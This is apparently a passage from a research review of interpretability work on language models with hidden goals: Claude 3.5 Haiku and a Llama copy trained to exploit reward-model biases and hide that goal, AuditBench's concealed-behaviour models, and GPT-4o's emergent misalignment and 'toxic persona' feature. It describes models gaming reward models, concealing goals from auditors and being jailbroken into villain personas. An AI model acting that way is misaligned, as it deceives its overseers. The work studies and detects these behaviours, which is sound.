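The advice to vote is harder to explain, because the model had practised it too, yet it disappeared completely when the researchers suppressed the goal features. One explanation is that any direct connection runs from politics to voting, and a question about law schools isn't political enough to activate it. If so, suppressing the features would be less likely to remove the advice when the question is about an election.

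The goal route is weak, but pushing the goal features in the negative direction still changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide the answer when two words have similar scores. Pushing features below zero is also a stronger change than switching them off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooking features give "chocolate" a score of 7, goal features add 1, and "vegetables" scores 6.5. The model outputs "chocolate", by 8 to 6.5. Switching off the goal features leaves "chocolate" ahead by 7 to 6.5, but reversing them, so that they subtract 1, puts "vegetables" ahead by 6.5 to 6. The change to "vegetables" therefore shows that the goal features can affect the answer, but not that the model needs them to output "chocolate".

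The same caution may apply to the other two replies. In the Dallas example, suppressing a feature meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. If the researchers did the same with the extra verse and the 9-1-1 advice, the drops are probably larger than they would be if the features were absent. A comparison with equally large random changes would also help. Still, "vegetables" is a sensible soup ingredient, so the change had not broken the model.

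A developer trying to repair this model would need to treat the two routes separately. If the goal features were removed, the model might still recommend chocolate for soup. Training on ordinary recipes might stop these recommendations but leave the goal in place, and it could then produce other behaviours on other topics.

### The character or the format?

Lindsey and colleagues describe the concept of reward model (RM) biases as tied "inextricably to the Assistant character". They think this was the simplest way for the Assistant to learn to pursue its goal. However, they took their measurements on conversations in a certain format.

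The main feature stayed active when the topic changed, which counts against attachment to a topic. It was almost never active in plain text, which counts against a change to everything the network writes. The experiment doesn't favor either of the other two attachments described at the start of the report, to the persona or to the format, because removing the template usually removes the persona too.

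In the attribution graphs, the RM bias features get input from features for AI as well as features for dialogue. A question about law schools doesn't mention AI, so the AI features are presumably active because the model represents the speaker who is about to reply as an AI. This is weak evidence that the RM bias features depend on the assistant character rather than just the chat format. But the model has only seen its chat format around an AI's replies, so the tags alone might activate the AI features.

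Features for Human/Assistant dialogue are no easier to interpret, because they might respond to the two tags or to the situation in which someone asks a helpful AI for something. It is similarly unclear what the GPT-4o features in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* respond to.

Two tests from the original audit did change the speaker. In one, the model wrote the user's next message in a chat, so the format stayed the same but the Assistant was no longer speaking. In the other, it continued a plain-text passage that described an assistant's behaviour in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples in the first test and 11.4% in the second.

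These tests measure whether the model reveals what it knows about the biases, not whether it acts on them. An explanation also fits more naturally in a passage about an assistant's behaviour than in a user's next message, so we can infer little about the format from the higher figure. At most, the results show that the model could sometimes draw on the documents when it was not writing as the Assistant.

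Better tests would measure the main feature directly, which researchers can do on any text without waiting for the model to do something biased. They could measure it in a plain-text story about an AI assistant, a chat where the grumpy fishmonger replies, and a chat with renamed speakers. They could also check whether the feature is already active on the user's words, which the model reads before it reaches the Assistant's tag. Activity there would suggest that the goal is attached to the conversation as a whole.

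Another useful test would be to suppress the features for Human/Assistant dialogue and see whether the RM bias features switch off. Suppressing the RM bias features shows that they cause the biased replies, but it doesn't test whether the dialogue features activate them, which the claim about the Assistant depends on.

### What the transcoder may have missed

The transcoder was not trained on chat data, which is partly a strength. A transcoder trained on chats might have learned a feature for the chat format itself, and researchers might have mistaken it for a feature for the goal. This transcoder learned its features from ordinary text, where the main feature has a clear meaning, and that feature was also active in chats.

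But a feature may mean different things in different kinds of text. The transcoder has no features for things that occur only in chats, so if the network does something there that it never does in ordinary text, the transcoder can only represent it with the features it has, and the nearest match may be misleading. The invented documents are about AI assistants and how developers train them, so a feature that picks out those documents could also respond a little to any text in which an AI assistant is speaking.

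Two findings suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its post-trained version, so features often keep their meaning. Suppressing the RM bias features also reduced precisely the behaviours that the documents describe, which we wouldn't expect if the features only represented AI assistants in general.

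Lindsey and colleagues believe the connection most likely formed during fine-tuning, but they infer this from the finished model. A direct check would be to apply the same transcoder to the model after it was trained on the documents but before it was trained to show the biases. If the main feature was already active in every chat at that point, then training the model to pursue the goal did not create the connection.

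The graphs have another weakness, which affects the chocolate result in particular. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, transcoders sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this, because a shorter route needs fewer active features. The researchers also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and transcoders that work on one layer at a time sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

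A cross-layer transcoder could show a direct connection from cooking to chocolate even if the model actually goes from cooking to the idea of RM biases and then to chocolate. The goal would then seem to matter less than it does. The change to "vegetables" fits this indirect route and a hardwired route equally well. Suppressing the herb and recipe features in the original model, while holding the goal features at their normal strength, would help to distinguish the two.

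The connection from dialogue features to RM bias features could also be a shortened chain that leaves out a middle step representing the Assistant's character.

Attribution graphs also leave out part of the computation. They copy the original model's attention patterns, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. At the start of a reply, information about who is speaking has to come from earlier tokens. If the goal also affects which parts of the user's question the model attends to, the graphs would not show that effect.

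Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. Suppression in the original model is therefore the stronger evidence. Biased endings fell from 49 out of 50 to 3, which is hard to explain unless the RM bias features matter.

### One model with a planted goal

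The researchers knew the goal before they began. The documents had also given the model an explicit concept of RM biases, and the transcoder had been trained on those same documents, so there was a single recognisable feature to find. A goal that emerged by accident might instead be spread over many features that look harmless individually, and a similar search might find nothing.

The training may also have favoured a goal that is always active. The model practised dozens of biases, on subjects from recipes to politics, and some of them, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, can apply in almost any conversation. Nearly every example therefore gave it a chance to do something a reward model would score highly. Keeping the goal active all the time, and using the topic only to select the behaviour, takes one general connection instead of a separate one for each topic. Training data about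 a single topic could easily favour a goal that is active only on that topic, as seems to have happened with the herb features and chocolate.

The ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no planted goal, has a similar circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found that its "Assistant" features connect directly to features for being unable to answer a question. These inability features are active by default, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name suppresses the default and the model answers "basketball". Here too, a default is active whenever the Assistant is about to reply, and the topic determines whether it affects the answer.

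The ordinary model also has features for harmful requests, which are active mainly in chat format. They receive input from many narrower features, for bombs and other dangerous subjects, that are active mainly in pretraining text. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning built this general concept from ones the base model already had. So fine-tuning can connect older concepts to conversations with the Assistant in a production model as well as in a specially built one. As with the hidden goal, though, these connections could be tied to the Assistant character or to the chat format.

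If strongly ingrained traits usually have connections like these, auditors could list the features that are active in nearly every chat and look for any that don't belong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this as a promising method. It would work whether the features were attached to the persona or to the format, since ordinary conversations involve both, but it would miss a goal that becomes active only on certain subjects. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their methods would be quite likely to miss important problems, and that finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

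They leave open how the Assistant's goals develop during fine-tuning, and under what conditions a goal becomes "baked in" to the Assistant instead of depending on context. One could start to answer this by training several copies of a model on the same documents and then having each practise a different number of biases, from one to several dozen. Measuring the main feature on unrelated questions throughout training would show whether and when it became active everywhere. Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the tools too. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have rebuilt the attribution graph method, and one public library supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It is unclear whether models of that size can learn a general goal from documents at all.

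## Other models given a hidden goal in training

Researchers have since released many more models with hidden goals or behaviours. One, built on Llama 3.3 70B, is a close copy of the model that recommends chocolate in soup. It also shows biases it was never trained to exhibit, and one of its features is active across many biases. But the researchers don't report whether that feature is active in conversations unrelated to the goal, which was the most important measurement from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

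### The replication in Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues started with a version of Llama already trained as an assistant and trained it on the same invented documents about reward model biases. They then told the model to get the highest score it could from a reward model, had it answer ordinary prompts, and scored each answer by the number of biases it exploited. They kept the answers in the training data but left out the instruction, so the model learned to exploit the biases without being told to.

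In place of reinforcement learning, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies. For a prompt $x$ with a high-scoring reply $y^+$ and a low-scoring reply $y^-$, it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the high-scoring reply becomes more probable relative to the low-scoring one. Anything the two replies have in common largely cancels out.

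The team tested five of the practised biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO made the model exploit both groups more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies also increased the practised biases, but it reduced the held-out ones to below their level after training on the documents alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter let through some replies that missed an opportunity to use a held-out bias. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to copy that omission. With DPO, both replies in a pair usually omit the bias, so the comparison between them doesn't teach the omission. If they are right, a few such replies can determine whether a goal spreads to new cases. The persona account would predict something similar, since a missed opportunity suggests an Assistant with particular habits rather than one that always wants a high score.

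### A feature on the biased words

The team examined the model's internals with a public sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activity on the Assistant's role tag across all the DPO prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, is active where the model exploits a bias, such as on unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and advice to vote. It is also active on the invented documents where they mention the Oxford study or describe a bias. In the original Llama, it is active mostly on technical and scientific text, from chemistry to machine learning, and the team describes it as related to reinforcement learning.

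If the goal were attached to the persona, the feature should be active whenever the Assistant is about to reply, even with no bias to exploit. The team reports no such measurement for the trained model. They looked at the feature on ordinary chats only in the original Llama, which had no hidden goal.

The way the team chose the feature gives a hint, because it means the feature was active on the Assistant's tag, before the reply began, for at least some prompts. But a feature that is weakly active in every conversation can have the same total activation as one that is strongly active in a few. The total also doesn't show whether training made any difference, because the feature may have been active on the tag in the original Llama too. The team doesn't report suppressing the feature to test whether it causes the behaviour.

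In the original training, the documents began with a special tag meant to stop the model from revealing its goal when it wrote from an empty prompt. Haiku may therefore have learned to produce talk of RM biases only after the tag or in a chat, which would help explain why its main feature was almost never active in plain text. This is a guess, but Llama's documents in the replication had no such tag, so researchers could test it by running the same 100 prompts through the Llama model in both formats.

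### Features at each stage of training

The team released the model at three stages: after the documents, after practice on the biases, and after training not to reveal its goal. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend, an independent researcher, followed four features through these stages. Hoffend had chosen them earlier because they respond differently to replies that hide the goal and replies that admit it. The numbers below are each feature's average activity on replies that hide the goal minus its average on replies that admit it.

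| Feature | After documents | After practice | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 (absent from the original Llama) | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (appreciative deflection) | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 (changes direction with training) | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features distinguish the replies only after the final training stage. They didn't do so after the model had learned about the biases and practised them, so they probably have more to do with how the model talks about itself than with the goal. An auditor who found these features would still have to look elsewhere for the goal.

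Feature 33404 is more surprising, because it is strongest before the model is trained to act on any bias. Hoffend reads it as a crude early signal to hide something. The feature might instead respond to a difference in wording, since only replies that admit the goal mention reward models. Either way, training on documents was enough to change how the network processes an assistant's replies.

Hoffend averaged the activity over each reply before applying the autoencoder, which is designed for single tokens, so the exact values may be unreliable. Hoffend also analyzed the replies without the user's questions and didn't include feature 30277. The same three stages could show when that feature becomes active in ordinary chats, if it ever does.

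### Reward models, reviewers and readers

If a model has learned the goal of pleasing reward models, it should follow a preference more often when told that reward models hold it than when told that someone else does. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by showing the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asking about a different article. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour reward models over the others grew by 11 percentage points. The increase in Llama was small and could easily be due to chance.

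Hoffend ran a more direct test on Llama. Each prompt contained one of five new preferences, attributed to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers, and one of three questions, such as how photosynthesis works. There were 50 replies to each combination, or 2,250 in total.

| Who has the preference | Replies that match it |
|---|---|
| Reward models | 600 of 750 (80.0%) |
| Peer reviewers | 600 of 750 (80.0%) |
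| General readers | 588 of 750 (78.4%) |

The differences are not significant, and Hoffend concludes that the model gives reward models no special treatment when it follows stated preferences. Hoffend estimates that the test would have detected a gap of 4 or 5 points. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the 750 replies for each evaluator came from only 15 prompts.

The test also had little chance of finding a difference. Any helpful assistant might follow a preference stated in the prompt, no matter whose it is, and the test included no comparison without a stated preference. The automatic checks were also lenient. A reply counted as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks, and as mentioning a historical figure if it contained the digits "18". If four of the five checks always passed and the fifth always failed, the total would be exactly 600.

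The published code also sends the prompts as plain text, without Llama's chat template. If Llama's goal is as rarely active in plain text as Haiku's, the goal may have been inactive throughout the test.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small set of extra weights that, when added to a model, make it describe what it has learned. They added these weights to the Llama model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers described 16 of the 52 biases, including one it had never been trained to act on, compared with two biases without the extra weights. None of the answers described a goal of getting a high score from reward models. This is only weak evidence against a single goal, because the training examples for the extra weights described only one behaviour per model.

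Together, these results make a general goal less certain in Llama than in Haiku. Llama may simply behave the way the documents describe AIs behaving, which would also explain why new preferences had so little effect. Its persona would still have changed, but it would not have the goal of pleasing reward models. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

### Behaviours taught by documents or by example

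Training on documents is one of several ways to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to compare the alternatives. They trained each model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, to play PRISM-4, a fictional AI from a fictional company, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every reply, while others appear only in relevant situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

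The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one set of models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. They trained the other set on 6,000 example conversations, using only the Assistant's replies as training targets. PRISM-4 showed the behaviour in half of these conversations and answered ordinary prompts in the rest. Each model then got one of two kinds of further training to stop it from confessing, which made 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

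An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour each time. The internal tools let the agent, for example, see which features were active or steer the model. The success rates below are for models given the milder kind of further training.

| | Taught by documents | Taught by conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions before further training | about 51% | about 9% |
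| Agent's success with chat alone | 40.2% | about 34% |
| Agent's average success with internal tools | 46.9% | about 34% |

Internal tools therefore helped with the document-trained models, but only by about 7 points. After the stronger kind of further training, they made the agent slightly worse on both sets. The best tool for the document-trained models had them continue many pieces of plain text. It used none of their internals and raised the agent's success rate to 86.6%.

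One case resembles the hidden goal in Haiku. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. The agent discovered this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and regulation on general questions that didn't mention regulation. But many of those questions were about the model's own goals and secrets, which might activate these features in the original Llama too.

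### What this may say about storage

AuditBench measured how often the agent found a behaviour, so any conclusion about how the network stores it is an inference. The best evidence comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

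$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activity at token $j$ of text $i$, with "ft" for the fine-tuned model and "base" for the model before fine-tuning. The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For example, when a model trained on false facts about baking was asked for a joke, adding the difference made it write about cake.

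Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a constant bias towards cake can help the network predict them all a little better. When they removed the trace from three models, each became worse at predicting its training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

A trace like this is attached to the network as a whole, since it appears without a chat template, an assistant or a related topic. But it is a trace of the subject, and the behaviour itself may still depend on the persona. Models trained on documents also practise describing the behaviour, while models trained on conversations practise only the behaviour. The document-trained models may therefore store a verbal description that they can use in any kind of text. That would fit their frequent confessions and the success of plain-text continuation.

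The difference may also come mostly from how much ordinary text was mixed in, rather than from the use of documents. Half of AuditBench's example conversations were ordinary, while the documents were all about the hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, their investigating agent could no longer reliably identify even what the training documents were about. They also found traces in models trained on conversations with a single theme, such as bad medical advice. A fair comparison would add 40,000 ordinary documents to the document training, or remove the ordinary conversations from the conversation training.

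Models can also be made to describe behaviours they learned from conversations. With the extra weights from Shenoy and colleagues, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once, so at least 22 of the 28 conversation-trained models did. In a smaller model, adding a single fixed direction at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which suggests that the model already held the information in an accessible form. *WaXup* (2026), a newer method of this kind, made its largest gains on conversation-trained models. In the three groups for which the paper gives figures, the reported gains imply that the rate of correct descriptions reached about 23% to 24% for both document-trained and conversation-trained models. The gap between the two kinds of model may therefore depend as much on the tool used to produce the descriptions as on how the network stores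 the behaviour.

### Is the behaviour attached to PRISM-4?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that the documents were enough to produce a behaviour when the prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4. They used this name in every test, so the behaviour could be attached to that character, to the Assistant more generally or to the chat format. Testing the model with another name, or none, would show whether the name matters.

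Some of their models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent had such a model write the user's messages instead of the Assistant's, it often produced users who said they worked there. This happened even in a model that had learned the behaviour from conversations where training counted only the Assistant's replies. So what the model learned about when to give praise also affected the user messages it wrote. The test doesn't show whether the model would give the same praise when writing another character's replies.

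## The role tag and the assistant persona feature in GPT-4o

AuditBench planted the hidden behaviours itself, so its researchers knew what to look for. But emergent misalignment is a side effect of training, and nobody knows in advance which features it involves. To find them, OpenAI's researchers compared the activity of GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Some features had become stronger and others weaker. The one that weakened most seems to represent the Assistant, but it is most active on the tag that opens each of the Assistant's replies. It could represent the character, the format or both.

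### What bad advice strengthened

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure and insecure code. They then gave every copy 44 open-ended prompts and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

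The copies trained on wrong answers or insecure code became misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that worse errors did more harm. The two results are hard to compare because copies trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues did not count as misaligned.

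To look inside the model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using only pretraining text. They then measured how much each feature's average activity over the 44 prompts had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}$$

Next, the team took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these ten features from the misaligned copies made the copies less misaligned.

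The most powerful of the ten features had only the tenth-largest increase. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to become a different character. Its peak activity distinguished these character-changing jailbreaks from others with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not all of that caused by bad legal advice.

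The team also investigated why training on bad advice would strengthen such a feature. They added the feature to the original model and measured how well the model predicted each set of training answers. Predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and worsened on almost every set of correct advice. The network can therefore fit the bad advice by strengthening this feature, without learning anything about cars.

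The feature can also give an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the copies still scored 0% for misalignment. (A score of 0% doesn't rule out misalignment that depends on a cue missing from the 44 prompts.)

Very little good data was needed to reverse the effect. The team took a copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice cut them to 0.5%, but the copy trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. The broad misalignment and the coding habit therefore seem to be partly separate. Good advice on an unrelated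 subject removes most of the misalignment, as we would expect if it belongs to the persona, but the coding habit responds better to training on code.

### A villain or a provocative tone?

Some of the best evidence that a character changed comes from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for insecure code or bad advice, without examples to copy. The original model's reasoning often identified it as ChatGPT. After training, the reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, or to DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. The chat format had not changed, so it cannot explain why the reasoning named a different character.

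The misaligned copies of GPT-4o don't all misbehave in the same way. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned copies.

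A different way of searching found a feature that looks even less like a character. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started from the problem that the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They took a model trained on bad health advice and collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair containing a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

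$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the model's activity at token $t$ of the prompt, and $\bar{a}$ is its average activity over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change in the activity would affect the training loss on the answer. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and increasing it would make the answer more probable.

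The feature that differed most between misaligned and acceptable answers is active on long political arguments. Steering with it produced violent and extreme rhetoric, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53%. It also ranked first in a second model with a quite different fault, endorsing users' beliefs when it shouldn't. A flatterer and a villain are different characters, but both may write in an over-the-top way, so some of what looks like a change of persona may be a change of tone.

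### What bad advice weakened

In a later post for OpenAI, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same autoencoder to study the features that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened. He tested whether adding a feature back would make the misaligned copies behave well again. Of the ten features that did this best, five concern advice or explanations, and two are active on answers in question-and-answer text. The other three are active on sad news, formal documents, and quotations in official announcements, which have no obvious connection to an assistant.

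The feature that had weakened most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Adding it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned copies, while each of the other nine made more answers incoherent. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature, based on several observations:

- In web text, it is most active on instructional articles, whose tone resembles ChatGPT's.
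- In chats, it is most active on the last token of the tag that opens each of the Assistant's replies, and no other feature is as active there.
- It is slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a chat), on "you" in the user's message, and on many words of the reply.
- Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them abstract and whimsical.
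- When the model answers the same questions once as the Assistant and once as the user, this feature ranks ninth among those that are more active in the Assistant's answers.

Adding toxic features to the original GPT-4o causes misalignment, and subtracting them from a misaligned copy reduces it. Adding assistant features to a misaligned copy restores good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original model often causes little misalignment. Dupré la Tour therefore describes toxic features as causing misalignment and assistant features as protecting against it.

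One way to understand this is to imagine several characters competing to write the reply, with the highest score winning. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Assistant | Storyteller | Villain | Who replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 1 | Assistant |
| Original, villain raised by 10 | 10 | 4 | 11 | Villain |
| Original, assistant lowered by 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Storyteller |
| After bad advice | 5 | 4 | 7 | Villain |
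| After bad advice, villain lowered by 10 | 5 | 4 | −3 | Assistant |
| After bad advice, assistant raised by 10 | 15 | 4 | 7 | Assistant |

Lowering the assistant's score in the original model lets one of many other characters reply, and most of them aren't villains. The whimsical answers GPT-4o gave without its assistant feature fit this explanation well. A simpler possible explanation is that several features support good behaviour, so subtracting one leaves the others in place.

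The asymmetry is less consistent in other models. Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models, using copies fine-tuned on good and bad advice about medicine, law and security. Bad advice again strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusals, safety and the assistant's identity. One jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But in Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the toxic feature that was best at causing misalignment didn't consistently remove the misalignment.

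In Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, restoring a weakened feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Restoring a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty worked just as well in Gemma 2, cutting the rate from 27.5% to 1.3%. A feature can evidently restore good behaviour without representing the Assistant, so the fact that GPT-4o's feature can do this is weak evidence that it represents the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues checked that random features hardly ever cause misalignment, but they don't report checking whether random features can remove it.

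### A persona feature on a formatting token

The last token of the role tag is a natural place for a model to store information about its reply. The model predicts the first word of the reply from its activity at that token, and it can use the same activity for later words through attention. By then it has processed the user's whole message, so this activity can hold information about who is about to speak, what the user wants and whether to refuse.

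In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to measure how much chat behaviour depends on template tokens. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared list of features. About 40% of the features found only in the chat version were active mainly on template tokens. The chat-specific features include some for false statements by the user, harmful requests, and questions about the model's own feelings.

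The researchers then ran the later layers of the chat model on activity from the base model, except at the template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own activity. They measured how far the resulting predictions $p'$ were from the chat model's normal predictions $p$:

$$D = \sum_{y} p'(y) \log \frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next tokens. Near the start of the reply, keeping the chat model's activity at these few tokens closed about half of the gap between the two versions. So a few tags carry much of what makes the model behave like a chat assistant. The rest must be elsewhere, and the experiment covered only one layer of a small model.

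A feature that peaks on a role tag may therefore have nothing to do with formatting. The peak shows where the model keeps the information but not what the information is about. Three other findings suggest that the GPT-4o feature does more than detect a tag:

- The autoencoder learned it from pretraining text, where it responds to explanatory articles.
- Steering with it changes the content and tone of the answers.
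- Bad advice weakened it, although the tags stayed exactly the same.

The third is the most useful, because a feature that only detected the tag wouldn't be expected to weaken. But the measured decrease is an average over all the tokens in the test conversations, and the post doesn't give a figure for the tag alone, so the feature may have weakened only on the words around the tag.

An instructional article also has no assistant in it. The feature passes part of the earlier test because it is active in ordinary prose, but it seems to respond to a style of writing rather than to characters who resemble the Assistant. Stories in which an AI assistant speaks curtly, or a normally grumpy fishmonger patiently explains how to fillet a cod, would help separate style from character.

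The comparison between the Assistant's and the user's answers has a similar limit. Because the questions are the same, features for their subject or for answering questions in general should be about equally active in both sets of answers. But the tag and the character change together, so a feature would rank highly in this test whether it represented the Assistant's tag, its character or its usual tone. The same difficulty arose with the dialogue features that activated the hidden goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would also help to know what the eight higher-ranked features represent, but the post doesn't describe them.

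Putting text after the Assistant's tag isn't enough to change the persona. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents placed in the Assistant's reply, after an invented user prompt, and this did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. Training on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with 5% incoherence. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the structure of the replies or their model-written style made the difference.

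### Directions that respond to prompts and to training

Another way to separate the character from the tag is to change the character through instructions and leave the tag alone. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), using Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method starts from a description of a trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. An automated process writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite, and the persona vector is the difference in average activity:

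$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

The researchers then tried system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The evil vector was already active before the reply began, and it was most active when the reply turned out to be evil. The format was the same each time, so the differences in activity must come from the instructions or the question. The model apparently had some internal prediction of how it would behave before it started to write.

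Training moves models along the same directions. For example, fine-tuning on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil and more likely to flatter and invent facts. Subtracting the vectors after training reversed these changes but also made the models less capable. Adding the vectors during training and removing them afterwards prevented most of the change with little loss of ability.

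The loss experiment in GPT-4o suggests why adding an evil direction during training can prevent the model from becoming evil. The toxic persona feature makes bad advice easier to predict, so training tends to strengthen it. If the researchers add the evil direction themselves, shifting the network that way lowers the loss by less. An inoculation prompt may work similarly.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to predict which training data would change a model's character. Training on real conversations that strongly activated the flattery vector produced more flattery than training on random conversations. Some of the examples they flagged, such as requests for romantic role-play, looked harmless to a human reader and to an AI judge.

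These directions seem to exist before a model becomes an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took evil vectors from various points in the training of Olmo 3's base model and added them to a post-trained version. A vector taken after 6 trillion tokens raised the judge's score for evil by about 20 points, and one taken after 13 trillion raised it by 7. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B into another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8% of answers misaligned, a small but broad effect.

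A persona vector represents a trait, not the character that has it. An evil vector could be active when the Assistant is evil, when it is playing a villain, or when a villain has replaced it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently when they play different characters, so a vector measured on the default Assistant may work less well on other characters.

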